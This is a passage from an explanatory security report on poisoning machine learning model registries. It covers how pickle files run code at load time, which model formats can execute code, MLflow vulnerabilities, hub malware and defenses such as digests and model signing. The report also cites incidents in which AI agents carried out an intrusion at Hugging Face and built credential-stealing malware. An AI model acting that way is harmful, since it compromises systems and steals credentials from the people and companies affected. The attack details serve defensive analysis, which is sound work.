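The argument that this behaviour is documented also depends on the files being trustworthy. MLflow skips these checks for most models on Databricks' platform, on the ground that the platform's storage protects those models from unauthorized changes. The bank can't rely on that reasoning, because its data science team and its training job can overwrite version 7.

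### From container start to the attacker's code

On Tuesday, an attacker added a call to version 7's model.pkl and left the original instructions in place. On Wednesday afternoon, card payments increase and Kubernetes starts another pod. If the bank's model server uses MLflow's PyFunc loader, the attack runs as follows:

1. The storage initializer downloads the three files of version 7. Copying files runs none of their contents.
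2. The model server starts in its own container and asks MLflow to load the downloaded folder.
3. MLflow reads MLmodel and imports the module it names, which is still MLflow's own scikit-learn module.
4. That module opens model.pkl, and the Pickle Machine starts on the instructions.
5. The machine reaches the added call and runs the attacker's code.
6. The machine finishes the remaining instructions and returns a working fraud-scorer. The server reports that it is ready, and Kubernetes begins to send it payments.

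The call at step 5 may last only a moment, but it can start a separate process that keeps running. An attacker can therefore get a command shell, as in Hawkins's scenarios, on a server that still scores payments correctly.

#### Under whose identity does the code run?

The code runs with the privileges of the process that loads the model, regardless of whose stolen credentials were used to upload the file to the bucket. In the payment system, the code can therefore do anything the model server can do.

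The server has several identities. Inside the container it runs as an operating system user, which determines the local files it can read or change. The pod has a Kubernetes service account and may also have a cloud provider role that lets it fetch files or query databases. The attacker's code can use all of these identities. If it sends requests to other systems, their logs will show the requests as coming from the fraud service, which contacts some of those systems all day.

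The code can read the keys in the server's environment variables and the card payments, and it can try to connect to any database or internal service that the pod can reach over the network. But it doesn't automatically get administrator access. If the serving role can only read from the bucket, the code can't use that role to change other models.

The access differs from one place to another, because several systems at the bank load fraud-scorer.

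| Where the model loads | Whose access the code gets | What may be in reach | What runs it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving pod | The fraud service | Live card payments, the service's keys and databases | A new pod, a container restart or a software release |
| Evaluation job | The testing pipeline | Labelled test payments, perhaps the right to approve a version | Another test of the same version |
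| Nightly retraining | The training job | Past payments, write access to the bucket, often a login to MLflow | The next scheduled run |
| Data scientist's laptop | The data scientist | Source code, notebooks, saved passwords | Opening the model again |

The serving pod has the most sensitive live data, but the training job may be more useful to an attacker who wants to keep access, because it is the only system in the table that has to write models.

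#### Why the code keeps coming back

The bank's own automation repeats the attack each time it starts the service, because starting the service includes loading the model. An attacker who loses a machine therefore doesn't have to break in again, as an ordinary intruder would. If traffic increases the number of pods from five to ten, the code runs in the five new pods, and a software release runs it again in every replacement pod. If a server uses several worker processes and each loads its own copy of the model, the code runs several times in one pod.

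If an engineer at the bank notices a strange process and deletes the pod, Kubernetes will start a replacement that loads the same file. Restoring the original model.pkl in the bucket protects new pods, but an existing pod reuses its downloaded copy when its container restarts. The engineers therefore have to restore the file first and then replace every pod that fetched the bad version.

Scheduled retraining may let the attack continue even after the bank deletes version 7. Once the attacker's code runs inside the nightly job, it could add itself to the next model before the job registers that model as version 8. If the bank then promoted version 8 to replace version 7, the same code would still be in production.

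### What the common formats can execute

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares the formats of the most widely used machine learning libraries. The table combines its results with those of Kellas and colleagues and with MLflow's documentation.

| Format | What can execute on loading | Findings from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
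| Pickle, joblib, cloudpickle | Any Python function the machine can import | Code execution is possible by design |
| PyTorch, unrestricted loading | The same, since the file is a pickle | Some libraries still load models this way |
| PyTorch, weights only | Functions on a short approved list | Known flaws in the restriction before PyTorch 2.10 |
| PyTorch pt2 | Mostly a stored graph of operations, but PyTorch loads some parts as unrestricted pickle | MLflow added a check on those parts for teams that refuse model code |
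| Keras (.keras) | Layers and functions named in a settings file, with Python code blocked by default | Several ways around the block |
| Keras (older HDF5 files) | Python code stored in the model | Keras ignored its safe mode for these files until 3.11.3 |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | A graph of TensorFlow operations, some of which could be abused | Code execution is possible by design, but with no known real attacks |
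| skops | Types that the library or the user has approved | Two flaws in the approval step, fixed in 0.12.0 |
| ONNX | A limited set of mathematical operations, which external libraries can extend | Code execution unlikely, though some operations could be abused in specific settings |
| safetensors | Nothing, since the file holds only weights | Independent security audits support its reputation |

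The Keras and skops rows are the most instructive because both libraries presented their formats as safer ways to share a complete model. Each format stores a description of the model as JSON, a plain text data format. JSON can't run code, but the description can name functions, and a loader that looks up and calls those functions works much like the Pickle Machine.

Digregorio and colleagues showed that loading a Keras model can run an attacker's code, even in safe mode. They wrote a settings file that named an ordinary Python function in place of a layer, and Keras called the function while building the model. Keras 3.9 restricted imports to a short list of trusted modules, mainly its own. The researchers then used Keras's own functions to turn safe mode off and load further code. Google, which handled the reports, eventually replied that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary".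 It declined to fix the problem with older HDF5 files, but the Keras team fixed it when the researchers contacted them directly.

The skops library shows the user a list of unfamiliar types in a file and constructs them only if the user approves. But for two kinds of entry, skops checked one field and used another to decide what to run, so a harmless name could pass inspection while a different function ran. Version 0.12.0 made the two fields agree. The documentation still advises users to load skops files only from sources they trust.

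PyTorch's weights-only mode, the default since version 2.6, keeps the pickle format but restricts which functions a file can call. Kellas and colleagues tested 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% contained a model that this mode couldn't load. Some libraries load such models by turning the restriction off. One is Flair, a text analysis library. In February 2026, HiddenLayer reported a code execution flaw in how Flair loads its language models with PyTorch.

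The safetensors format has resisted these attacks best, mainly because it does little more than store weights. But the weights are useless without code that describes the model's structure. If that code comes from a trusted library already on the server, an attacker who replaces the weights can spoil the predictions but can't run a program. If it comes from Python files in the same folder as the weights, the attacker can run code by editing those files, without changing the safetensors file.

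The files in a model's folder can also determine which format the loader uses. In the MLflow code that HiddenLayer examined in 2024, the format used to save a scikit-learn model determined how MLflow later loaded it. If the bank saves version 8 with skops, an attacker with write access to the folder may be able to replace it with a pickle and change the format setting in MLmodel to match. A safe format therefore protects the bank only if the serving machine refuses to load other formats.

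## Has registry poisoning been used in real attacks?

As of 6 December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of an attacker poisoning a company's private registry and getting the changed model loaded in production. None of the incident reports discussed below describes one, although a company may have reported a case somewhere less prominent.

Each type of available evidence covers only part of a registry poisoning attack. Security researchers have demonstrated that poisoning works. Criminals have attacked servers that run machine learning platforms, from which they could attempt it. They have also put harmful code in models on public hubs, but these were models they had published themselves.

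### Demonstrations

Hawkins's team at IBM poisoned models on clients' platforms with the clients' permission, which is the closest thing to a real case. The attack therefore works outside a laboratory, but nobody has shown criminals using it.

At Black Hat USA 2024, a security conference, JFrog presented a larger scenario that includes the route from a malicious hub model to a company's private registry. In that scenario, the attacker can take over the registry with a data scientist's saved credentials, or through a missing login or a software flaw. Once every model in the registry carries the attacker's code, the machines that load them spread the infection further, much as a worm copies itself from machine to machine.

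An infected machine can pass the code on through the registry only if it can write to the registry or its storage, which JFrog doesn't spell out. At the bank, the nightly training job can do this, but a serving pod with read-only access can't.

JFrog's researchers tested parts of this chain. They built a Keras model that opened the calculator program when loaded, and found that uploaded models could run code on two serving platforms, KServe and Seldon Core. On KServe, the code couldn't reach models in other pods without another flaw. On Seldon Core, all the models shared one container, so a malicious model could alter the others. JFrog presents the full chain as a scenario and doesn't report running it from start to finish. A worm of this kind is plausible, but there is no public evidence that anyone has built a working one.

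### The August 2026 attacks on MLflow

Attacks on MLflow servers are well documented. The most serious known wave used CVE-2026-64849, a flaw in MLflow's webhooks, which are messages the server sends to another system when the registry changes. A user can ask MLflow to send a test message and see the reply. According to SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, a default MLflow server accepted requests for these tests without a login.

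The flaw is a server-side request forgery, which means that an attacker can make a server send requests to places the attacker can't reach directly. The official record, MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), describes a check that MLflow made too early:

1. The attacker asks for a test message to an ordinary public address.
2. MLflow checks the address and accepts it.
3. The website at that address redirects MLflow to an internal address, and MLflow follows the redirect without a second check.
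4. MLflow returns the internal system's reply to the attacker.

MLflow also looked up the website's domain name again when it sent the message, so an attacker who controlled the domain could point it to a different address after MLflow had checked it.

The attackers' main target was the cloud metadata service, an internal address where programs on a cloud machine can get temporary credentials with the permissions of the machine's cloud role. Someone with no MLflow account could therefore gain the MLflow server's access to the company's cloud.

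Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026) reports that the flaw was disclosed on 2 August and given a CVE number on 17 August. The security company watchTowr recorded attacks within hours of the CVE assignment. On 19 August, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, and urged US federal agencies to install the fix within two weeks.

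The flaw affects every version before 3.15.0. MLflow added a protection against forged requests in 3.10.0, but attackers could get around it. Upgrading to 3.10.0 fixed the multipart upload flaw, CVE-2026-2651, but left teams exposed to this one.

Yordan Ganchev of watchTowr told Cyber Daily that the evidence for these attacks came from honeypots, decoy servers that security companies run to attract and record attackers. The honeypots recorded attackers trying to extract credentials from cloud-hosted MLflow systems. Neither news report names a company that lost credentials or describes an attacker changing a model.

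### From stolen credentials to a poisoned model

Nobody has publicly documented an attacker using credentials from an MLflow server to poison a model, so this step is an inference, but it needs few assumptions. In MLflow's default setup, the server handles uploads for its users, so it needs write access to the artifact store. If that access comes from the server's cloud role, an attacker who steals the role's credentials can also write to the store.

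The outcome depends on what the role can do. The table applies several possible permissions to fraud-scorer.

| What the stolen role can do | What the attacker could probably do with it |
|---|---|
| Read the model bucket | Copy fraud-scorer, but not change it |
| Read and write the model bucket | Overwrite version 7's model.pkl and wait for the next serving container to load it |
| Write to the registry's database | Change the source address of version 7, or move the "production" alias |
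| Change cloud permissions | Give itself write access to the bucket, then overwrite model.pkl |
| None of these | Nothing to the model directly, though other systems may be in reach |

The attacker in the second row has essentially what Hawkins needed on SageMaker, but still has to find the right folder. Permission to list the bucket's contents might be enough for that.

The record of another MLflow flaw supports the inference. MITRE's *CVE-2026-4035* describes how an attacker can make the server send secrets from its environment, including cloud storage credentials, to an address of their choice. The record warns that this "could lead to artifact poisoning" and to code execution in other environments, but the warning doesn't report an attack. MLflow fixed the flaw in version 3.11.0.

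The attackers in August may not have needed the credentials to poison a model. On a server without logins, anyone who could reach the webhooks could presumably also register a version or move an alias. The attackers that watchTowr observed went for cloud credentials instead, which suggests they cared more about the company's cloud account than its models. But a honeypot is a poor place to look for poisoning, because it has no live payment service behind it to make poisoning worthwhile.

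### What attackers have done on AI servers

Attackers have also tried to exploit a second MLflow flaw, CVE-2026-2652, which let people use parts of a server without logging in, even after its owner had turned on user accounts. CrowdSec's *MLflow Authentication Bypass (CVE-2026-2652)* reports attempts from 129 internet addresses, beginning on 20 July 2026. CrowdSec, a security company that tracks attacks across a network of users, classified 79% of the attempts as aimed at taking over infrastructure, 17% at preparing for ransomware and 5% at stealing data.

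CrowdSec concludes that attackers want the machine, not the models. Its percentages support this less strongly than they appear to. The published exploit is the same single request for a list of jobs, whatever the attacker plans to do next, and CrowdSec doesn't explain how it assigned a purpose to each attempt. It also has no separate category for model tampering, which an attacker could do after taking over the server.

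Microsoft (2026) provides better evidence of what attackers do once inside, because its investigators followed three actual compromises, though none involved a model registry.

- LiteLLM passes requests from applications to AI model providers. Attackers stole credentials from its running process, used one to read its database, and prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency.
- RAGFlow helps language models answer questions from a company's documents. Attackers changed its start-up files so that their code loaded with the service and captured new passwords for AI providers.
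- Kestra runs automated workflows. Attackers used it to run commands, search other containers for secrets and mine cryptocurrency.

The LiteLLM attackers took a secret from a server and used it to access the data store behind that server. An attacker would need to do the same to get from an MLflow server to a model bucket. The known LiteLLM attackers read and copied records, whereas poisoning requires changing stored data.

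The RAGFlow case is also closer to registry poisoning in how the attackers' code could persist. It could run again whenever the service restarted, as long as the altered files remained, much as code in a poisoned model runs whenever a server loads the model. Attackers evidently want that kind of persistence, but these attackers didn't need a model file to get it because they could already edit the application.

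Attackers were targeting machine learning servers well before 2026. JFrog's 2024 research cites an investigation by the security company Oligo, which found that attackers had exploited thousands of servers running Ray, a platform for distributing machine learning jobs. Ray accepted jobs without a login, so here too, attackers could run code just by submitting a job, without poisoning a model.

#### The intrusion at Hugging Face

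In July 2026, an intruder broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, the largest public host of models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processed uploads. The intruder then took cloud and cluster credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. An autonomous system of AI agents carried out the whole intrusion. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had been involved (Fortune, 2026).

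An intruder who could change popular models at their source could reach a very large number of companies. Hugging Face reported on 16 July that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models. This is a weaker assurance than it gave for its container images and published software packages, which it described as "verified clean", and it doesn't cover the private models that Hugging Face also hosts. The intrusion is best treated as a near miss, because the intruder took powerful credentials inside a model host but nothing in the disclosure indicates that a model was changed.

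### Malicious models on public hubs

Public hubs provide the clearest evidence that people distribute harmful code as models. On 24 November 2026, JFrog reported a campaign in which an AI agent had apparently built, uploaded and tested the malware. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes JFrog's findings. The agent, ARTEX, is designed for attacks and ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing it.

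The agent published what looked like a small Llama language model, but the files contained a program for stealing credentials instead of usable weights. The program could run through pickle files, or through Python files that came with the model if the user had turned on trust_remote_code. Fourteen seconds after the upload, it ran on the agent's own machine. It posted the agent's OpenAI key and database password to Hugging Face, which let researchers see who had built it.

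Five hours later, the same account published a second model, which had no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. It appeared to target a particular model-serving platform, and it looked for stored models and the settings of databases and other services. Both models also tried to take the Kubernetes credentials of the container they ran in. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victim.

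A company that loaded either model on a server could have lost the kind of credentials an attacker needs to poison a private registry. But the campaign did not use the credentials it collected to alter anyone's models, so it matches only the beginning of JFrog's worm scenario.

Another public case may have reached more people. On 7 May 2026, HiddenLayer found malware in one of Hugging Face's top trending repositories, a copy of an OpenAI model. Like other hub attacks, it relied on people trusting an imitation. The malware came in a separate script that stole information from Windows computers. HiddenLayer reported over 200,000 downloads in a day but thought the number was probably inflated (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026).

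#### What scanner counts measure

Automatic scans give much larger numbers. Protect AI, a security company that checks files on Hugging Face, reports in *4M Models Scanned* that by 1 April 2025 it had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models.

These figures count issues flagged by a scanner, not attacks. The flagged models averaged nearly seven issues each. A scanner can also flag a harmless model, because in many formats the features that rebuild a legitimate model can also run an attacker's code. JFrog, which sells a competing scanner, has advertised that its product removes 96% of the false positives from scanners on Hugging Face. That is a share of the false positives, not of all alerts, so it can't be used to work out how many of the 352,000 issues were malicious.

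Even a perfect count of malicious public models wouldn't show how often registry poisoning happens. Protect AI's totals cover only published files, so they exclude the bank's bucket. A scan of public uploads also doesn't check for the sign of poisoning, which is a difference between the file a company approved and the file its servers load.

### Is the attack rare, or does it go unseen?

Registry poisoning is probably rare. Attackers can make money quickly by stealing credentials or mining cryptocurrency, while a poisoned model is useful to them only after another machine loads it. An attacker who has taken a powerful cloud role may be able to read the bank's payment database directly, and would then gain little from changing fraud-scorer. Many of the MLflow servers under attack may not feed an important service. CrowdSec found that 34% of the targeted organisations were small offices, and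 suggests that they were running MLflow on a machine that someone had set up for a project.

These reasons apply mainly to opportunistic attackers, who search the internet for exposed servers and take whatever is easiest. A registry is most useful to an intruder who has targeted a particular company and has only limited access inside it. Honeypots are unlikely to record this kind of intruder, who has no reason to attack a decoy on the public internet.

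Poisoning would also be easy to miss. Suppose an attacker steals the MLflow server's cloud role and overwrites model.pkl. The registry still shows version 7, and the storage log shows an upload by MLflow's own role, which uploads model files every working day. Unless the bank compares the file with a digest recorded at approval, it may not notice the change. An engineer who later finds a strange process on a serving pod might blame a software package without examining the model.

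Some companies might not know they have a server to investigate. Robbie Mueller of the security company ArmorCode told Cyber Daily that organisations may not list their MLflow systems accurately or know which of them are open to the internet. Outside researchers find malicious models on Hugging Face because anyone can download and scan the files there, but they can't see inside a private registry, and its owner may prefer not to publish what turns up.

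The difficulty of detecting poisoning is not evidence that it is happening, because it could explain a lack of reports of almost any crime. Attackers who mine cryptocurrency or steal large amounts of data tend to get noticed. If they often used poisoned models, some investigators would probably have traced an infection back to a model by now, particularly when the infection returned after every restart.

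The absence of a public case is therefore fair evidence that opportunistic criminals do not yet commonly use poisoning. It is much weaker evidence that careful intruders with a specific target are not using it. A company can determine whether its own models were poisoned only if it kept the right records. If the bank recorded a digest of every file in version 7 when it approved the model, it can check those digests against the files in the bucket today. Without digests, it would need older copies of the files or complete upload logs. If it kept neither, it may have no way to find out whether someone changed the model last spring.

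## What do registries and deployment tools check before a model is loaded?

To keep Tuesday's file from loading on Wednesday, the bank needs a digest of the approved model.pkl, kept where the attacker can't change it, and a tool that refuses to load any file that doesn't match the digest. None of six common platforms is known to provide both by default for models stored as ordinary files in a bucket.

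### Six platforms compared

The MLflow, Databricks and SageMaker rows in the table come from the fields each platform documents for a model version, in MLflow's *Class ModelRegistry.ModelVersion*, Databricks' *Model Version* and AWS's *ModelPackageContainerDefinition*. The KServe rows come from Kliukovkin. The evidence for Azure ML is Hawkins's successful file swap, and the evidence for Vertex AI, Google's machine learning platform, is a successful test attack by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. No check stopped these attacks, but the platforms may still offer one that nobody had turned on.

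| Platform | Digest tied to a version | Check at loading | Cryptographic signatures | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow (open source) | None in the record | No recorded digest to compare | No field for one | Loads the files at the version's address |
| Databricks Unity Catalog | None in the record | No recorded digest to compare | No field for one | Loads only versions whose upload is complete |
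| SageMaker | Optional ETag, a label for the file's contents | Not documented, and Hawkins's swapped file ran | No field for one | A version needs no ETag |
| Azure ML | Unconfirmed | Hawkins's swapped file ran | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Vertex AI | Unconfirmed | Unit 42's replacement model ran | Unconfirmed | Daily scans for hub models whose authors have gone |
| KServe, files from a bucket or hub | None | None | Proposed | Serves whatever the storage returns |
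| KServe, model in a container image | Yes, if the deployment names the image by its digest | By the container runtime | Possible with a separate policy tool | Depends on how the team names the image |

MLflow's record of a model version has 18 fields, including its creator, training run, test metrics, tags and the address of its files, but no field for a digest. A team can store a digest in a tag, which is a free-form label, but must then write its own code to check the downloaded files against it.

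Databricks' record has no digest either, but the platform makes it harder to repoint a version or overwrite its files. In Unity Catalog, its main catalogue, the call that updates a version can change only the comment, so an attacker can't use it to point version 7 to another folder. Databricks also keeps registered models in storage that it manages. Databricks says its older registry, for example, copies each model into a secure location at registration, so someone who later overwrites the training job's original output doesn't change the registered copy. This protection depends on keeping attackers out of the managed storage, and MLflow skips its loader checks there on the same assumption. The status READY, which a version needs before anyone can load it, means only that the upload has finished.

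SageMaker comes closest to recording a digest. Amazon's storage gives every object an ETag, which changes when the contents change, and a model version's record can include the ETag of its model file. But the field is optional, and AWS doesn't state that SageMaker checks it against the file at deployment. Such a check would have helped against Hawkins's attack, because the attacker's credentials could write to storage but only read SageMaker's records, so the new file's ETag wouldn't have matched the recorded one.

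AWS's *S3ModelDataSource* describes another way to give SageMaker a model's location, with optional ETags for the model's address and for a manifest (a list of files). If SageMaker compared only the manifest's ETag, a changed model.pkl with the same name would presumably pass, because the manifest would not have changed.

SageMaker offers a firmer option for the container image that holds the serving code, because a team can include a digest in the image's address to fix the exact image. The bank could therefore pin the code that loads fraud-scorer and still leave the model itself open to replacement.

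### What promotion approves

When a team promotes a model version, it usually approves the registry record and the test scores attached to it. In an example from MLflow, a team marks a version as cleared for deployment with the tag `validation_status:approved`. The tag is attached to the version's entry in the registry, and nothing connects it to the contents of the model file, `model.pkl`.

Databricks can automate promotion with a deployment job. In a simple template from Databricks, the job evaluates a model version, waits for approval and then deploys it. Databricks' sample approval step, *approval*, fetches the version's tags and by default uses the one with the same name as the approval task. According to Databricks' *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog*, the model's owner and anyone with a separate tagging privilege can set tags. A team that gave out this privilege for routine labelling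 may therefore have let more people approve releases than it intended.

On SageMaker, approval is a status in the version's record. The command that changes it, documented in AWS's *update-model-package*, also has an option for the inference specification, the part of the record that describes the containers and model files to deploy. Before letting reviewers run the command, a team should check whether they could also use it to change what they are approving.

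None of these approvals fixes the files, which can change on either side of it. Version 7 of fraud-scorer might go through these steps:

1. At 9:00 on Monday, the evaluation job downloads model.pkl, tests it and records the scores in the registry.
2. At 11:00, an attacker with write access to the bucket replaces model.pkl.
3. At 14:00, an engineer reads the scores, tags version 7 as approved and points "production" to it.
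4. At 14:05, a new serving pod downloads the attacker's file and loads it.

The evaluation job should compute the digest from the copy it tests, and the engineer should approve that digest along with the scores. Recording a digest at 14:00 would be too late, because by then the folder holds the attacker's file.

Databricks suggests copying a model version to the production catalogue, running any further tests there and only then moving the alias. This helps with the gap between testing and approval because the tests can cover the production copy instead of the one in the test environment. But the tests don't protect that copy from a later swap like Tuesday's.

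### Why a checksum beside the files is not enough

The bank might add a fourth file to version 7's folder, listing the SHA-256 digests of the other three. Each serving pod would recompute the digests after downloading and compare them with the list. This would catch a damaged download or an accidental overwrite.

A SHA-256 digest stored in the same folder as model.pkl wouldn't stop an attacker who can write to that folder, because they can replace both files. SHA-256 needs no key, so anyone can compute the digest of the changed model. A stronger unkeyed hash function wouldn't change that.

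The expected digest has to be stored where the attacker can't change it. A tag in the registry would be enough against a data scientist who can write to the bucket but has no registry rights. It would fail against an intruder who has taken over the MLflow server, which can often change both the files and the records. The bank could instead keep the digest in the deployment configuration, under the control of a different team.

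Keeping the digest in the service's configuration would make aliases less convenient for the bank, because each promotion would have to update the digest as well as the alias. The tradeoff is reasonable for the bank, because an attempt to deploy an unapproved version by moving the "production" alias to it would then fail too.

A signature can safely be stored beside the model files, since an attacker without the private key can't make a valid one for a changed model. But the attacker can delete the signature file to get past a checker that accepts unsigned models, so, as Kliukovkin points out, a checker must treat a missing signature as a failure.

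### Checking a model while it downloads

Kliukovkin's July 2026 study explains why checks designed for container images miss most models on Kubernetes. At a stage called admission, Kubernetes can inspect a pod's configuration and reject the pod before it starts. If the configuration names a container image by its digest, an admission tool can check the image's signature, and the machine running the pod will then fetch that exact image.

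When a model is stored in a bucket, the configuration contains only its address. The storage initializer downloads the files after admission, so no admission tool examines them. A tool could look up the model during admission, but the files could change before the download begins. The check therefore has to happen in the storage initializer, which currently passes files on without checking them.

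Kliukovkin writes that enforcement on this path "remains manual", which is a comment on the available tools, not a measured result. One existing add-on can check signatures in pods that a team has labelled, but it works separately from KServe's own download code. Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe check signatures itself, and the proposal was still under review in July.

Under the proposal, the deployment configuration would contain an expected digest, a rule about who must have signed the model, or both. The digest would be computed from a list of every file in the folder and each file's own digest, so a change to either MLmodel or model.pkl would fail the check. A team could choose "enforce" mode, in which the pod would not start if the check failed for any reason, including a missing signature or a crash in the checking program. In the alternative, "warn" mode, the pod would start anyway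 and report the problem. Kliukovkin intends warn mode only for teams moving to the new system and says it provides no protection.

In enforce mode, an attacker with write access to the bucket could easily cause an outage. They could damage model.pkl and stop the bank from starting new fraud-scorer pods, possibly during a busy hour. Kliukovkin accepts this risk. An outage is visible, and the pods already running would continue to score payments.

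The proposal would not stop someone who can edit the deployment configuration from changing the expected digest. Another container in the same pod might also be able to alter the files after the check, although the model server would have read-only access. If the server's container restarts within the pod, it reuses the files without checking them again.

#### What the check costs

Checking a model at every start would be hard to justify if it made large models much slower to deploy. To measure the delay, Kliukovkin used model folders of 14 and 140 gigabytes, about the size of language models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each folder held a small working scikit-learn model padded with random data. A third folder of 2 gigabytes downloaded too quickly to give a reliable result. The storage server ran on the same cloud machine as Kubernetes, so outside network traffic couldn't affect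 the times.

| Median time | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download only | 190.3 seconds | 2,220.4 seconds |
| Compute the digest during the download | 190.4 seconds | 2,219.8 seconds |
| Compute the digest after the download | 203.6 seconds | 3,406.8 seconds |

Computing the digest during the download added almost no time, because the processor could do it faster than the data arrived. Computing it afterwards added 7% for the smaller model and 53%, or nearly 20 minutes, for the larger one. The larger model didn't fit in the machine's 32 gigabytes of memory, so the program had to read the whole model from disk again.

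The proposal's author ran these tests on one machine and has published the scripts and data so that others can repeat them. The measured times don't include checking a signature, which may require contacting an outside service. Still, speed is a poor reason to skip checking digests. Fraud-scorer is probably far smaller than either test model, so the bank would hardly notice the delay.

#### Models packaged as container images

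A team can also package the model as a container image, which brings it under the existing admission checks. KServe can load such an image in two ways. The older method runs it as an extra container in the pod. The newer one attaches it to the model server as a read-only folder, but admission tools then need custom settings to find the image.

The first start from an image is slower because Kubernetes writes the whole image to disk and then unpacks it. For the 140-gigabyte model, both methods took about 76 minutes to reach a first prediction on a machine that had never held the image, compared with 39 minutes from a bucket. Later starts on the same machine take only seconds because the image is cached. For a service that often adds pods, loading from an image is therefore much faster overall, as well as easier to verify.

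The container format alone doesn't provide this protection. Kliukovkin has written a third method, still under review in July, in which the storage initializer downloads the image itself. This works on older clusters, but the download happens after admission, so the model goes unchecked, just like one downloaded from a bucket.

### Fetching a model by name

An attacker may not need write access to anyone's storage if a deployment tool fetches models by name from a public hub. Unit 42 demonstrated this with a technique it calls Model Namespace Reuse.

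Hugging Face identifies a model by its author and model name, in the form Author/ModelName. If an author deletes their account, Hugging Face makes the author name available again. Anyone can then register it, create a model with the old model name, and receive the download requests of every program that still refers to the original model. The programs' owners may notice the problem before that happens, because downloads fail until somebody registers the name.

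Users get no such warning if the original author transferred the model before deleting the account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the model's new home, so programs that use the old name keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. If an attacker registers the old author name and uploads a model with the same name, that model takes priority over the redirect, and the programs download it without interruption.

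Unit 42 tested the attack on two cloud platforms:

- Vertex AI's Model Garden lets customers deploy selected Hugging Face models directly, with a green check mark on those that Google has verified as deployable. Unit 42 found several verified models whose authors no longer existed. It registered one of the author names and uploaded a replacement model that opened a command shell. When Vertex AI deployed the model, Unit 42 gained access to the container that served it, which had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud.
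- Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, had the same weakness in its model catalogue. The replacement model gave Unit 42 a shell on the serving endpoint, with the endpoint's own permissions in the customer's Azure environment.

Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist and blocks their deployment. The scan could still miss a deleted account if an attacker registers its name again before the next scan, because the author would appear to exist.

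The check mark on Vertex AI has the same weakness as an approval tag in MLflow. Google had verified a model, and the check mark stayed with the model's name after its contents changed. The bank would face a similar risk from a nightly job that copies a language model from Hugging Face into its private registry. If the original author closed their account, the job could copy in an attacker's model and register it as a routine update.

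Unit 42 also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names an attacker could register. Some used such a name by default, so a user could download the model without choosing it. Kaggle, a Google-owned data science site, also offered several vulnerable models, so a company could receive a replaced model from a catalogue it trusts without using Hugging Face directly.

Unit 42 recommends requesting a specific commit, which is a saved state of a model's repository, instead of the latest one. The commit's identifier depends on its contents, so an attacker who takes over the name can't simply reuse the identifier for different files. The download would fail, which is disruptive but much safer than loading the attacker's model. For important systems, Unit 42 recommends scanning and checking the model, then keeping a copy in storage the company controls. The company then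 no longer depends on Hugging Face, but anyone who can write to its storage can still replace the copy.

### How many models have signatures?

*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) examined 63,182 Hugging Face model repositories as they stood in August 2022 and found that only 132 of them, or 0.21%, had any signed commits. Of the 199 organisations whose identity Hugging Face had verified, only two had a repository with signed commits.

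In *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) compared Hugging Face with three registries for other software. They counted what people published in 2023 and checked whether the signatures were valid.

| Registry | What people sign | Signed in 2023 | Valid signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java) | Package files | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (container images) | Image versions | 1.0% | 100% |
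| PyPI (Python) | Package files | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (models) | Commits | About 0.06% | 23.9% |

On Hugging Face, about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits were signed, and 296 of those had valid signatures. Schorlemmer and colleagues couldn't determine why the others failed, because Hugging Face doesn't publish its users' public keys. Their figure isn't evidence of a decline from the 0.21% that Jiang and colleagues found, because the earlier study counted repositories rather than commits. Even a valid commit signature covers only one set of changes to a model, and unsigned changes may come before or after it.

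Maven Central is the only one of the four registries that requires signatures, which probably explains most of its lead in signing. Docker Hub had a dedicated signing tool, and all of its signatures were valid. Well-known attacks and new security standards had no visible effect on how often people signed. For model registries, this suggests that requiring signatures and making them easy to create would achieve more than further publicity about poisoning.

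Since then, some large publishers have started to sign whole models. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. It describes itself as the first major model hub to do so. IBM offers signatures for its Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing uses. Both companies use tools from a project at OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, which has released version 1.0 of its software for signing and checking models.

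These announcements show that signing large models is practical, but they don't show how many companies check the signatures. Users of both NVIDIA's and IBM's models have to download the signature and run a separate program to verify it. NVIDIA suggests building this step into automated pipelines. If a company doesn't, its servers will load an altered copy of a signed model as they would the original.

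Publishers' signatures also don't cover models that companies train themselves, such as fraud-scorer. The bank would have to sign each version itself, protect the signing key from the people and jobs that can write to the bucket, and set up its servers to reject any model without a valid signature.

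## How does model signing work, and which attacks would it stop?

If the bank had signed version 7 of fraud-scorer when approving it, and its serving pods had rejected any model without the bank's valid signature, Tuesday's model.pkl would never have loaded. The bank could have used OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), the format NVIDIA and IBM use for the model signatures they publish. A signature check is strong against an attacker who can only change stored files, but does little against one who controls the job that trains or signs the model. It can also fail against simpler attacks if the bank checks too few files, checks them too early or doesn't specify whose signature it expects.

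### Signing and checking three files

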